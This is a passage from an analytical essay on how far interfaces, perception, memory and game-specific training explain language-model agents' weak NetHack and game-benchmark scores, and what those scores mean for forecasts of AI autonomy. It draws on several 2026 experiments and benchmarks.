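Another objection is that even if the interface is to blame, agents could have the same trouble at work. Employees cope with old software, cluttered screens and badly scanned forms. An agent that cannot find its way around a map made of keyboard characters may also struggle with an insurer's claims system from the 1990s. ARC Prize makes a similar argument about its own games, and keeps the minimal harness partly because it believes a future general AI should be able to manage with it.

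Employers, though, can often change the interface. They can connect an agent directly to the claims database instead of making it read the screen, and the same connection serves every later claim. Models have also become fairly good with ordinary screens. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 72.6 percent on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and took roughly 40 minutes per task. The company's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7 percent and took 75 minutes. The newer model still missed more than a quarter of the marks, on tasks much shorter than a week's work.

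Failures on long tasks with a good interface are harder to explain this way. Two weeks before GPT-6 Astra won NetHack, Ronacher (2026) described in *Astra for Coding* how he gave the model a weekend to build a variant of the programming language Python. The model chose its own way of working, managed its own memory, kept notes in a folder and started other agents to help. After 35 hours and about 4 billion tokens, it had written a great deal of code, none of it valuable in Ronacher's judgement. One hands-off experiment with an ambitious goal cannot show how common such failures are. But the model was free to design its own working methods in both projects, so a narrow interface cannot explain why it won the game and failed at the software. One difference is that playing NetHack badly gets the character killed, while a programming project can go on for days producing useless code.

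## How much perception and interface explain

If the set-up causes the low scores, models should play much better with better commands or a clearer view of the dungeon. In tests, better commands have helped far more than pictures of the game.

### The same view with different commands

In September 2026 Cupiał and colleagues published the most careful test of how much the commands matter. They had 14 models play NetHack with the same observations, instructions and game settings, and varied only the list of available actions. One list had primitive actions, one had the 78 skills in their CodeHack library, and one had both.

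Each skill is a Python program that keeps reading the state of the game while it runs. If the model calls "explore", the program may walk the character through several rooms. It stops when it finishes, cannot go on, the character loses health, or a hostile monster comes within reach. The model then chooses the next skill.

Thirteen of the models were open ones, many of them small, and the strongest was OpenAI's GPT-5. Each played 64 games with each list, except GPT-5, which played 32 because its games were expensive. That makes about 2,600 games, a much firmer basis than the five games per model behind the 2024 scores. The averages over the 14 models were:

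| | Primitive actions | Both | Skills only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BALROG progression | 0.69% | 1.88% | 1.98% |
| Deepest dungeon level | 1.19 | 2.79 | 2.88 |
| Tokens per game | 6.7 million | 3.5 million | 1.7 million |
| Cost per game | $4.35 | $1.36 | $0.59 |

Games cost less with skills than with primitive actions because the models had to reply only about a fifth as often. GPT-5 accounts for most of the average cost, at about $50 per game with primitive actions and $6.44 with skills, but the average for the other 13 models also fell, from roughly 80 cents to 14 cents.

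GPT-5's progression also rose the most, from 1.78 to 4.64 percent. It reached dungeon level 4 in 84 percent of its games with skills and in 3 percent, or one game out of 32, with primitive actions. It reached level 8 in a quarter of its games with skills and in none with primitive actions.

The researchers also gave GPT-5 seven of the shorter MiniHack tasks, where skills raised its success rate by an average of 55 percentage points. With skills, it almost always found the staircase in a level of rooms and corridors. In a task that requires finding a wand of death and killing a minotaur with it, success rose from 28 to 97 percent. The hardest task, Quest-Hard, combines a large maze, the threat of starvation, a river of lava and a minotaur. GPT-5 never completed it with primitive actions but did in 25 percent of attempts with skills.

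### What a near tripling amounts to

Average progression with skills was 2.9 times the average without them, but the average without them was close to zero. Only 13 percent of games with primitive actions reached the second dungeon level, compared with 72 percent of games with skills. Of the games with skills, 29 percent reached level 4, 12 percent reached level 6, and fewer than one in 200 reached level 10. NetHack has more than 50 levels, and skills moved the average game from the first to about the third.

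The share of the gap that the skills closed is hard to measure because progression is not a linear scale. Human players' chances of winning need not rise by equal amounts from one level to the next. Measured in percentage points, the skills closed about 1 percent of the distance between the primitive average and a win. Measured in dungeon levels, they closed between 3 and 4 percent of the distance to level 50. Measured in ratios, a win scores 145 times the primitive average, so models would need between four and five such improvements in a row, of which the skills supplied one. Even the ratio measure, which attributes the largest share to the interface, leaves about four-fifths of the distance.

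The researchers also limited each game to 5,000 steps and stopped it after 150 steps without progress. GPT-6 Astra's winning game lasted 37,140 turns, so these agents had little chance of winning however well they played. The limits may have lowered the scores of the best players with skills, but they cannot explain why so many games ended on the first few levels.

The results do support one prediction of people who blame the set-up, that better commands should help strong models most. With primitive, single-step actions, all 14 models reached average depths between 1.00 and 1.59. With skills, the averages ran from 1.19 for the 4-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 to 5.73 for GPT-5. In the Llama family, skills multiplied the depth by 1.7 for the smallest model and by 3.0 for the largest. The primitive actions had therefore hidden real differences between models, and a forecaster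 who looked only at those scores would have thought GPT-5 barely better than a model small enough to run on a laptop.

But the skills revealed only modest ability. The best model in the study averaged less than six levels, even with help that no human player gets.

### When a skill is missing

No skill library covers every situation in NetHack, so Cupiał and colleagues tested the effect of removing part of theirs. They sorted its 78 skills into five families by topic, removed one family at a time, and had Gemma-4-31B, one of the stronger open models, play 64 games under each condition. They ran the test once with skills alone and once with primitive actions also available.

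Removing the skills for exploration, navigation and search hurt performance most. These include the commands for taking the stairs, so without them an agent restricted to skills had great difficulty reaching deeper levels. Agents that could fall back on primitive actions generally lost less, but this removal still hurt them most. Removing the skills for doors and terrain was the next most harmful, followed by removing those for combat.

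In one game, a guard found GPT-5's character in a vault and demanded that it drop its gold. The library had no skill for this, so GPT-5 eventually fell back on primitive commands to drop all 650 pieces, walked out along the corridor and went back to exploring with skills. In another game, the skill for ranged combat returned a message that the character had no suitable weapon. GPT-5 threw a javelin with primitive commands, killed the monster and then used a skill to collect its weapons.

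These are good decisions that a model with no understanding of the game would not have made. But GPT-5 was slow to reach the first one. Before dropping the gold, it opened and cancelled unrelated menus, called the exploration skill when it could not work, and walked north and back south. Cupiał and colleagues noticed that GPT-5 sometimes switched to primitive actions too late or used them aimlessly.

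Offering both lists gives a model more options but also more ways to choose badly. On average, models with both lists kept 95 percent of the progression they achieved with skills alone, at more than twice the cost. Results varied widely. Several models did slightly better with both, but the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 fell from 0.89 percent with skills alone to 0.13 percent.

### Judgement inside the skills

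These results are hard to interpret mainly because a skill can contain judgement as well as keystrokes. With emergency_escape, the model has to recognise that the character is in danger, but the programmer has already worked out how to get away. A better score with this skill available is therefore partly due to the programmer.

Several other skills raise the same problem. Fix_trouble appears from its name to deal with whatever has gone wrong. Goto_choke_point sends the character to a narrow place where monsters cannot surround it, a tactic the agents in the 2024 games failed to use. Dip_for_excalibur refers to a trick, which few beginners would discover alone, for getting a powerful sword. Each skill comes with a short description, so the list also works as advice on what a good player does. Cupiał and colleagues wrote the list from human knowledge of the game and corrected it after watching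 people and GPT-5 play with these skills.

The standard test includes some such advice. Paglieri and colleagues give every model a list of actions that includes a suggestion to engrave the word "Elbereth", which frightens many monsters away. But the model must still decide when to engrave it and must enter the commands correctly.

This objection applies most strongly to the MiniHack results. For these tasks, CodeHack adds skills with names such as cross_lava_river and freeze_lava_wand. A model that sees these names no longer has to discover how to cross the lava, which the 2024 models failed to do. Part of the rise from 0 to 25 percent on Quest-Hard may come from this help.

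Exploration is a less obvious case because it seems mechanical, yet the 2024 agents did it badly. A skill that explores a level decides where to go next and keeps track of what the character has seen. The removal test showed that exploration skills mattered most, so the largest gains came from code that does some of what the benchmark was meant to measure. Readers should discount those gains heavily if they think exploration is central to autonomy, and much less if they think an agent at work could write or buy such a program.

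One reason not to credit everything to the programmers is that, when primitive actions were available, removing the skill family containing emergency_escape, fix_trouble and prayer was not among the three most damaging removals. Skills for getting around mattered more than skills for getting out of trouble. This evidence is weaker than it looks because it comes from one model whose games averaged about four levels, and food, curses and long-term equipment matter more to a character that survives longer.

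The other reason is that results with the same skill library varied widely by model. Average progression ranged from 0.23 percent for the smallest Gemma 3 to 4.64 percent for GPT-5. If the code accounted for most of the progress, the smallest Gemma 3 would have scored much closer to GPT-5. Choosing well among the skills is evidently a large part of what remains of the game.

A cleaner experiment would keep only the skills that carry out a decision the model has already made, such as walking to a named room or putting on a particular helmet, and compare the scores with those from the full library. The removal test cannot replace this experiment because it divided the skills by topic, and several of the families mix simple tasks with tactical advice.

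### Pictures and redrawn maps

CodeHack did not change how the model saw the game, so its results don't measure how well models read the map. Paglieri and colleagues tested this in 2024 by running the benchmark with and without pictures. In NetHack, a coloured picture replaced the map drawn in keyboard characters.

The overall averages are hard to compare because the text version covers six games and the picture version omits one of them, TextWorld, which has no visuals. On the five shared games, Claude 3.5 Sonnet improved from about 31 to 35 percent when it received pictures, Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed at about 25, GPT-4o fell from 31 to 23, and the largest Llama model with vision fell from 31 to 21.

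Pictures also affected models differently in Crafter. With them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet rose from 32.7 to 37.3 percent of achievements, a gain about as large as chance could produce over ten episodes. The large Llama model fell from 31.7 to 14.5 percent, which chance does not explain. In NetHack, Claude's average rose from 0.58 to 1.16 percent, within the noise of five games, and GPT-4o's stayed at 0.37. People would find the pictures much easier to read than a block of keyboard characters, but the pictures did not get any of these models past the opening levels.

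Unfamiliar graphics evidently do not explain the models' poor scores on Crafter. The models may have seen few pictures like the game's flat tiles, so the researchers redrew it with Minecraft's three-dimensional graphics, which appear all over the web. All five models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI scored lower than before, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet dropped from 37.3 to 25.5 percent. Paglieri and colleagues suggest that Claude may have coped better with images because Anthropic had trained it to operate computers. If so, training can reduce this weakness. Models have become much better at reading screens since 2024, so the results are more useful for interpreting the old scores than for judging what current models can see.

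Puzzles allow a more controlled test of perception, since nothing attacks the player and the whole board is in view. *TopoBench* (Maniparambil, Hoehing et al., 2026) tests models on grid puzzles that involve connecting points, closing loops or dividing the board into symmetrical regions. Tokenizers split these grids as unevenly as they split NetHack's map, so the researchers rewrote the same puzzles as comma-separated numbers, with a separate entry for each cell.

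The change had large effects in both directions. On Bridges, a puzzle about joining numbered islands, Gemini 3 Flash improved by 37 percentage points and GPT-5 Mini by 12. On Undead, which requires following lines of sight through mirrors, DeepSeek V3.2 got worse by 26 points. Adding a picture did not reliably help. A model's score on a puzzle can depend heavily on the text format of the board, and no single format suits every puzzle.

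Maniparambil and colleagues then tested DeepSeek V3.2 on 50 hard Bridges puzzles, with and without a program it could consult that tracked the board. The model solved 40 percent without the program, 46 percent when the program reported facts such as how many bridges each island still needed, and 50 percent with a fuller set of reports. Adding a freshly drawn map to the smaller set of reports lowered the result to 42 percent. These differences are a few puzzles each, and the researchers tried the tools on one model and one type of puzzle. The results fit the idea that the model had trouble working out the relevant facts from the grid but reasoned fairly well once it had them.

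If that holds for NetHack, telling the model that the nearest unexplored door is twelve steps east would help more than giving it a neater map. CodeHack's exploration skill uses such facts without showing them to the model, which may be partly why it helped so much.

The same study also found a weakness that does not seem to be perceptual. When the researchers started DeepSeek V3.2 on a wrong path from the first move of a Bridges puzzle, its success rate fell by 21 points because it carried on without noticing the mistake. Instructions to plan and backtrack produced no meaningful improvement. People on the other side of the dispute point to similar early, unexamined commitments in games.

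Reformatting a grid does not always help models read it. In *Stuck in the Matrix*, a 2025 study of spatial reasoning, models searched for words in grids of letters. Neither several other layouts nor a plain list giving the row, column and letter of each cell significantly improved their results. Removing the spaces between letters, which had helped on a different task, made the search much less accurate.

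### The January 2026 harness

Kenny, the blogger who later ran GPT-6 Astra's winning game, had already tried to fix most of these problems together. *It's 2026. Can LLMs Play Nethack Yet?* (January 2026) describes Glyphbox, a harness Kenny built to see whether current models could get anywhere near the Amulet. The model could call functions that found a path to a chosen spot or explored a level automatically. The harness also removed old screens from the model's record, kept a moving window of recent events and let the model write notes.

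With these aids, GPT-5.2 reached 12.56 percent in the best of 37 games, according to Fox and colleagues. That is a low score for a harness that removed many of the usual reasons for poor play. The model no longer had to walk one square at a time, count columns to find a door or remember everything unaided.

GPT-6 Astra did better on BALROG's plain interface, where its best score in only five games was 20.61 percent. The older model finished well behind, even though it had better commands and played more games, which gave it more chances of a lucky score.

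With the plain interface's simple commands and short record of the past, a strong enough model could therefore score well above the 2 or 3 percent seen in 2024. Measuring exactly how much the model and the interface each contributed would require matching runs of GPT-5.2 on the plain interface and GPT-6 Astra in Glyphbox.

For forecasting, the better-controlled CodeHack figures suggest multiplying a plain NetHack score by two or three to correct for clumsy commands, at least in the early levels. They give no reason to apply the same correction to time horizons. METR's agents work on software tasks, where they can write scripts, so they already have much of the help that CodeHack and Glyphbox had to add.

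## How much memory and learning from failure explain

Better commands do not make up for a missing record of what the model has done. When a model with BALROG's 16-observation window searches the same room twice, the cause could be a weakness in the model or the missing history. To tell which, researchers can use the same model and vary how much history the harness keeps.

### What a model sees and what it can look up

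A language model retains nothing between replies except what it learned in training, so its only record of a game is the text the harness sends it for each reply. The context window, the longest text the model can take in at once, is now often a million tokens or more, but the full record of a long game can exceed ten million. Models also use a text less reliably as it grows, an effect researchers call context rot. Harnesses therefore shorten the record. Some delete the oldest part, while others use compaction, in which the model writes a summary and continues from that, losing whatever the summary leaves out.

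Fox and colleagues call the text in the context window "accessed" and whatever the agent could look up "accessible". An agent may fail to use a fact because the harness never saved it, because the agent did not look for it, or because the agent found it and drew the wrong conclusion. All three can look like forgetting to someone watching the game, but saving more of the history fixes only the first.

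Short notes are easy to search but may leave out something that matters later, like the altar on the third level, while a complete record soon becomes too long to read.

### A log that the agent searches with code

PRO-LONG, the method that Fox and colleagues developed, keeps a full record of the game and relies on the agent's programming ability to use it. After every action, the harness adds the action and the resulting state of the game to a text file, and it never summarises or deletes an entry. Before its next move, the agent can search the file for a word or analyse it with a short Python program. In NetHack, such a program could collect every position the character has occupied on a level and list the areas it has not visited.

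The comparison agent also had a good deal of memory. It ran on the same model with the same coding tools, had a context of about 250,000 tokens, and could write notes and helper programs in files. It lacked only the automatic log. The experiments therefore compare a complete record with whatever the agent chose to write down.

Most of the tests of why the log helps used GPT-5.5 on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with undisclosed rules. The agent scored 41.2 percent on average with the log and 24.0 percent without it. When Fox and colleagues cut the context from 244,000 tokens to 64,000, the agent with the log scored 44.3 percent, a change small enough to be chance, while the score of the agent without it fell steadily. Wiping the agents' own files after every call lowered the score by half a point with the log and by about four points without it.

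But the log helped little when the agent could only read it. That agent scored 23.1 percent, no better than the agent with all the tools but no log. Adding keyword search raised the score to 27.2 percent, and adding Python raised it to 38.3 percent. The benefit of memory therefore depends partly on how well the model can use it. The models of 2024 were much worse at programming and would probably have gained less from the same log.

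The benefit also depended on the game. Both agents did well when the current board showed nearly everything a player needed. But in a maze game with two blocks that move together, the agent with the log scored 100 percent in all five attempts, while the agent without it averaged 34.2 percent.

### Five games in the same dungeon

Fox and colleagues tested whether a NetHack agent could learn from its own deaths. The agent played five episodes in a row, called a lifetime, and the log from earlier episodes stayed available in later ones. Each episode allowed up to 20,000 actions. The agent could submit up to 30 actions at a time, and the software interrupted a batch if the character took damage, changed level or met a new monster.

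They ran 10 lifetimes with the log and 10 without it for GPT-5.6, and 15 of each for Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. They took the best progression from each lifetime and averaged these best scores:

| Model | With the log | Without the log |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 24.5% | 13.5% |
| Kimi K3 | 11.3% | 5.1% |

The log raised GPT-5.6's result by a factor of 1.8 and Kimi's by a factor of 2.2. Both agents also received written warnings about beginners' mistakes, such as climbing the stairs on the first level or eating old corpses. The warnings cannot explain the gap between the two agents, but they make both sets of scores hard to compare with BALROG's.

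A best-of-five score overstates an agent's typical performance, especially if its results are erratic. Suppose a steady agent scores 5 percent in every episode, while an erratic one has a one-in-five chance of scoring 25 percent in each episode and otherwise scores zero. Both average 5 percent. The steady agent's best of five is still 5 percent, but the erratic agent's averages about 17 percent without any learning, because it has a 67 percent chance of at least one good episode in five. In practice, GPT-5.5 with the log averaged 41.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3 in single attempts, and 60.1 percent when Fox and colleagues counted the best of five independent attempts at each game.

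Both NetHack agents had five episodes, so the measure inflates both their scores. It would favour the log unfairly only if the log made scores more erratic without improving them. The individual lifetimes suggest that the agents learned. Several lifetimes with the log had scores below 5 percent in the first one or two episodes and later reached 20 to 40 percent, while most of those without it stayed near zero. Luck alone would have produced as many good games early as late. The evidence for Kimi is weaker. Its best score in any lifetime rose from 12.6 to 37.9 percent in the fourth and fifth episodes, but each maximum comes from a single game.

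In the first episode, every agent was weak, and the log gave only a modest advantage. An agent with the log could look up every earlier moment of its game, but it still played about as badly as one that relied on its own notes. All scores on the standard benchmark come from first games, so forgetting during a game seems to explain only a small part of why they are low, perhaps because many characters die before the agent has much to forget. There were exceptions, such as the best of GPT-5.6's ten first episodes with the log, which reached 25.66 percent. That is higher than GPT-6 Astra's best on the standard test, though Astra had half as many games and no coding tools.

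All five episodes of a lifetime also used the same seed, the number from which the game generates its random events. The agent therefore got the same starting dungeon each time and could learn where its stairs, useful items and dangers were. NetHack normally builds a level only when the character arrives, so how much of the deeper dungeon repeats depends on how the software handles its random numbers. A fixed seed weakens one of the main arguments for using NetHack as a test, that a player cannot reuse a route.

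The agent may also have learned general lessons, such as to retreat from a troll sooner. Fox and colleagues' design cannot show how much of the improvement came from each kind of learning. Giving the agent a sixth episode on a new seed, with the log still available, would help separate them, because only the general lessons would carry over. Knowledge of one particular place still matters for forecasts about work, though. An employee who stays with one company keeps working with the same database and customers, and much of their usefulness comes from knowing how that database and those customers behave.

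### Discarded reasoning in ARC-AGI-3

A harness can also discard the hidden text in which current models reason before they reply. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra in its standard harness, with notes alone, and in the one that also preserves the reasoning and condenses long conversations. It did so at six settings for how much the model reasons before it answers, four of which are in the table:

| Reasoning setting | Notes only | Reasoning preserved |
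|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best scores, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, come from different reasoning settings, but the gap is at least 35 points at every setting. The amount of reasoning changed the score by as much as 45 points with notes alone, but made almost no difference with the history preserved. In the standard harness, the model probably spent much of its effort rediscovering things it had already worked out. On games that both harnesses solved, the one that preserved reasoning used 49 percent fewer tokens. The gap with no reasoning suggests that keeping the conversation also helped, since there was little hidden reasoning to preserve.

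An earlier OpenAI model had the same problem. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8 percent in the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after each action. That score was a poor guide to how well OpenAI's models would explore unfamiliar worlds a few months later. By November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* page listed GPT-6.2 at 100 percent and the best Google and Anthropic models above 97 percent.

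NetHack has not followed the same course, partly because the games differ. ARC-AGI-3's games are deterministic, so an agent that has worked out the rules can predict exactly what a move will do. It can also reset a level that goes wrong. A NetHack player who knows all the rules still has to deal with random events and cannot undo a death.

### Was forgetting ever a limit on autonomy?

People who blame the test set-up have a strong case here. The log is a text file, PRO-LONG's basic instructions are about 30 lines long, and any company that left an agent working for a week would keep a record of what it did. GPT-6 Astra kept notes in files during its NetHack win. If saving a file removes a weakness, that weakness should not push back the date when we expect AI to work autonomously.

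This argument covers only lost records. A game's software can log every event, but work also depends on information that nobody writes down, such as a decision made in a phone call. An agent may also learn little from its history even when all of it is available. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents*, a 2026 paper, points out that many tests check whether an agent can recall past events, but few check whether experience improves its later actions.

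*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) measures that improvement on series of related problems resembling real work. In one series, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with deliberately obscure labels, and earns more for using fewer queries. It should need fewer as it learns the layout. Halfway through, the table names change, making some of what the agent has learned wrong.

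To separate learning from ability, they ran each system with its history and again with a fresh start on every problem. The gain is the share of the possible improvement that the history produced:

gain = (average reward with history − average reward without) / (maximum reward − average reward without).

An agent that averages 40 out of 100 from fresh starts and 55 with its history has a gain of 15/60, or 25 percent.

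The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole conversation kept in the context window, gained 25.4 percent. Several systems built to manage memory did worse. One that maintains a playbook of lessons gained 8.6 percent and cost the most to run. Other research also supports using raw history over summarised notes. *EvoMemBench* (2026) compared 15 memory methods and found that keeping a long context remained highly competitive. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey, describes an experiment in which an agent kept rewriting its notes. The notes helped at first but eventually left the agent worse off than having no memory.

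So a forecaster can treat the loss of records as an engineering problem that is easy to fix. The 25.4 percent is harder to dismiss, because that system could see its history and still missed about three-quarters of the possible improvement. Part of the shortfall may be unavoidable, since nobody knows the best possible way to learn most of these tasks. But Asawa and colleagues also saw systems keep early, mistaken beliefs after feedback had shown that their answers were wrong, which a longer log would not correct.

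### Learning a board game by playing it

The clearest test of learning from failure uses Earthborne Rangers, a card-based wilderness game. In the current design, described on Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* page, a model plays the first five days of the campaign ten times in a row, with 21 objectives available each time. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours. The model can practise on the first eight playthroughs, and its score is the better of the last two. It has the rulebook, a card lookup tool and a folder for notes. For most models, the harness compacts the conversation at 250,000 tokens, so the model can only be sure of keeping a particular detail by writing it in the notes.

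When Epoch AI launched the benchmark in July 2026, the scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat over 30 playthroughs, far below the 20 objectives an expert achieved. Newer models beat older ones only because they started higher.

The models made many mistakes they could have learned from. Damage in the game takes the form of fatigue, which removes cards from the player's deck and ends the day when none are left. An expert takes about 0.6 points of fatigue per round, and a player making random moves takes 3.5. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1 and did not improve. The choice of deck can double the score a player could reach, but the models tried few of the available types, even though most of their playthroughs did not count.

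Poor notes were part of the problem. Epoch AI gave the models an experienced player's advice, which should have made up for gaps in their own notes. With this advice, they achieved between 2 and 3.5 more objectives but remained well below the expert. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more. The models therefore had trouble carrying out good advice as well as discovering it, which fits the rotten-food failures in NetHack.

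These results are now out of date in important ways. Epoch AI measures learning by comparing a model's score after practice with its score in a run of only two playthroughs, where it has to do well immediately. In July, practice barely changed scores or lowered them. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had gained 5 objectives from practice in one experimental setting, and other frontier models had gained 2 to 3. Their average scores are now above the median of the people Epoch AI paid to learn the game, and occasionally match the best of them, who achieved all 21 objectives.

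GPT-6 Astra got a perfect score in more than half of its attempts by exploiting a single overpowered card, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou* page, which summarises the benchmark researcher's reports. Earlier models had used the card without discovering its full potential, and the best human player had used the same trick, so finding it was a real achievement. But the trick let Astra avoid much of the fatigue management and route planning that the game is meant to test. Epoch AI has since banned the card, and Astra's published score comes from games without it.

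The harness also affects these scores. Epoch AI found that GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when the harness compacted its conversation earlier, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Those differences amount to between two and three objectives, about as much as most frontier models gain from practice. Generality Labs, an auditor that Epoch AI hired, criticised the benchmark for failing to bring out what models could do. It also found that agents filled their notes with irrelevant anecdotes and left contradictions in them. Epoch AI declined to make the agents reorganise their notes regularly, because it wants to measure whether they do so unprompted.

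Nobody yet knows how much of the July failure a full log would have prevented. Informal trials with code execution, and with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex, did not significantly improve results, but those setups resemble Fox and colleagues' agent without a log. A direct test would give the agent the complete record of every playthrough in a form it could search with code.

The July result still matters because models that did not improve with practice were already good at long software tasks. Opus 4.8, which did not improve at the board game, is newer than Opus 4.6, whose time horizon had already passed the 8 hours in Wyeth's bet. Horizons could therefore grow without much ability to learn from experience, probably because METR's tasks come with clear instructions and do not require knowledge from earlier tasks. Poor results at the board game are weak evidence that an agent will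 fail at a single long project, but better evidence about jobs where an employer expects a worker to improve over several months. The gains between July and October suggest that this weakness is shrinking quickly.

*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to such jobs. It has 120 sets of five related professional assignments, and an agent must pass each assignment to unlock the next one in the set. Agents keep their saved notes and skills throughout. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7 percent of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3 percent of the sets. The scores reflect ability as well as learning, since an agent that fails the first assignment for lack of skill cannot attempt the other four. When the testers gave agents feedback on a failed submission and one chance to revise it, the median gain across 17 systems was 5.3 percentage points.

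## Whether training on a game closes the gap and carries over

An agent that searches its own log can play better in its fifth game than in its first without any change to the underlying model. Training does change the model, and people who attribute low scores to lack of practice expect training to raise those scores quickly. A forecaster also has to ask whether training improves the model at other long tasks or only at the game.

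### Training on NetHack

For years, training did little to improve programs that play NetHack. *Insights from the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (Hambro, Mohanty et al., 2022) describes a competition open to both hand-written programs and trained neural networks. The best hand-written program had a median score nearly three times that of the best entry with a network. Even that entry was a hybrid that used its network for fighting and hand-written rules for much of the rest. *NetHack is Hard to Hack* (Piterbarg, Pinto and Fergus, 2023) reports a gap of more than four times, perhaps because it leaves out the hybrid.

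The winning program also played poorly. Its median in-game score was 5,300, just above a beginner's, while human games that end in a win average about 7 million.

Hambro and colleagues explain the gap by noting that a programmer could write a whole strategy into the code, whereas a network had to find one by trial and error in a game with many possible actions and few rewards. Networks also struggled to connect a result with a much earlier action. The winning team's strategy for food took little code. Its program ate fresh, safe corpses until full, ate stored rations when hungry, and prayed when fainting, but no more than once every 500 turns. These rules noticeably improved its results, especially for characters who were weak in combat. Language models that knew far more about NetHack were still neglecting food in January 2026.

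Piterbarg and colleagues trained networks on games recorded from the winning program. Their best network beat earlier ones by 25 percent in median score when it could also practise in the game. However, they found that scaling up alone would not close the gap.

Language models should have an advantage here because they already know the rules. Cupiał and colleagues tested this in 2026 with two small models, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 with 4 billion. They trained each model separately with primitive actions, with skills, and with both, and rewarded it for increases in the game's points. The averages over the two models, before and after training, were:

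| Actions available | Depth before | Depth after | Progression before | Progression after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primitive actions | 1.13 | 1.50 | 0.21% | 1.74% |
| Both | 1.65 | 4.89 | 0.92% | 3.51% |
| Skills only | 2.47 | 5.18 | 1.54% | 3.91% |

The gain in depth was 7.2 times larger with skills than with primitive actions, but the gain in BALROG progression was only about 1.5 times as large. The skills mainly helped the agents descend. Progression also credits experience levels, so the agents with primitive actions had evidently learned to fight and grow stronger while staying near the top of the dungeon.

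The trained agents relied on a few routines. When Llama had both kinds of action, training made it concentrate on exploring, taking the stairs, fighting at close range, opening doors and searching for hidden ones. Llama also gave far fewer invalid commands. It learned something useful, but far less than it would need to manage a character for tens of thousands of turns.

Copying a stronger player worked about as well as practice. The researchers recorded 1,024 games by Gemma-4-31B, a larger model, and trained the small models to imitate its choices of skill. The two models then averaged 3.45 percent, slightly above Gemma's own 3.21 percent. Reinforcement learning after imitation raised the average to about 4.9 percent and the depth to 5.7.

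The best of these agents, the Qwen model, reached 5.25 percent and an average depth of 5.86. GPT-5, with the same skills but no training on the game, had reached 4.64 percent and 5.73. So a modest amount of training made up for GPT-5's vastly larger size, at least on the first few levels. But NetHack has more than 50 levels, and none of the trained agents reached an average depth of six.

However, the runs were short. Each took less than a day on eight high-end graphics processors, and according to the published settings, a model made at most about a million decisions before testing. The experiment therefore shows that practice helps quickly at first, but it cannot show where the improvement would stop.

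### Training on Crafter and Craftax

Trained agents also began far behind people in Crafter. In Hafner's original tests, the best agent scored about 10 percent after a million steps, while human experts scored about 50 percent. Researchers have since moved to Craftax, a harder successor with nine floors, 67 achievements and games that can last 100,000 steps.

*Lessons from reaching level 6 in Craftax* (Cornelisse, 2026) describes a network of only 14 million parameters that learned Craftax from scratch with a standard reinforcement learning method. After 20 billion training steps, it earned 71 percent of the maximum return, made armour, learned to cast fireballs and reached level 6, two levels above the final boss. The 71 percent figure appears to describe the game Cornelisse posted, so the network's average may differ.

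The network would not have got far by chance alone. Cornelisse ran an untrained network through 1,000 games of up to 10,000 steps each. It entered the dungeon in about four of them and never unlocked 53 of the 67 achievements.

A person making two moves a second without sleeping would need more than 300 years to play 20 billion steps. Paglieri and colleagues estimate that people master Crafter in hours. Craftax is harder, but even someone who needed 500 hours to play it well would have made only 3.6 million moves at that rate, less than one five-thousandth of the network's total.

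The comparison is unfair to the network in one respect, because a person already knows what a tree is and that zombies are dangerous, while the network had to learn everything from rewards. A language model also starts with that knowledge, and it seems to help a great deal. In *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026), GPT-6 Astra played one game of Craftax with no extra training and earned 51.4 percent of the maximum reward in 2,304 steps. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 15.8 percent over five games under the same conditions.

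People had supplied some of the planning through the harness, which gave the model strategic advice for each floor, such as when to stop gathering materials and go down, and kept a structured memory of plans and landmarks. Scores also depended on how the game was displayed. With the same harness and reasoning set to high, Sol averaged 11.4 percent when the game appeared as a grid of symbols with a legend, 3.7 percent with pictures, and 0.3 percent with Craftax's original text, which lists the coordinates of all 99 visible squares. Part of what looks like a lack of practice in Craftax may therefore be trouble reading the display.

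### From one game to another

If practice builds a general ability to plan and persist, a model trained on one game should improve at others. The closest test uses MiniHack, which shares NetHack's engine. Cupiał and colleagues gave its seven tasks to the Llama model before and after training on NetHack. The model's success rate rose from 12.2 to 24.8 percent with primitive actions and from 56.5 to 61.8 percent with skills. Most of the gain with primitive actions came from finding a staircase among rooms and corridors, which the model had practised in NetHack. With skills, it got worse at finding a wand and killing a minotaur, and Quest-Hard, the hardest of the seven tasks, remained unsolved.

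Results for other games are mixed. *Why Do LLM Agents Fail in Exploring New Environments?* (2025) trained an agent on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. On a larger board with two boxes, an agent trained on a small board with one box did better than an agent trained directly on the larger board. But the researchers concluded that it was difficult to carry the skill over to FrozenLake, a game about crossing a grid without falling into holes.

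*Orak* (2025) trained models on records of ten video games and found clear gains on two others, Super Mario and 2048, but one of the training games used the same kind of grid and the same four moves as 2048. *Game-RL* (2025), which trained models that read images, measured gains of 1.16 to 3.82 percent on unfamiliar games.

*lmgame-Bench* (2025) gives the most detailed picture of what carries over. Its researchers trained one copy of Qwen2.5-7B on a tiny version of Sokoban and another on a tiny version of Tetris. They then tested both on other tasks, including Blocksworld, a puzzle about restacking blocks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop in which the agent has to find and buy a suitable product. The success rates were:

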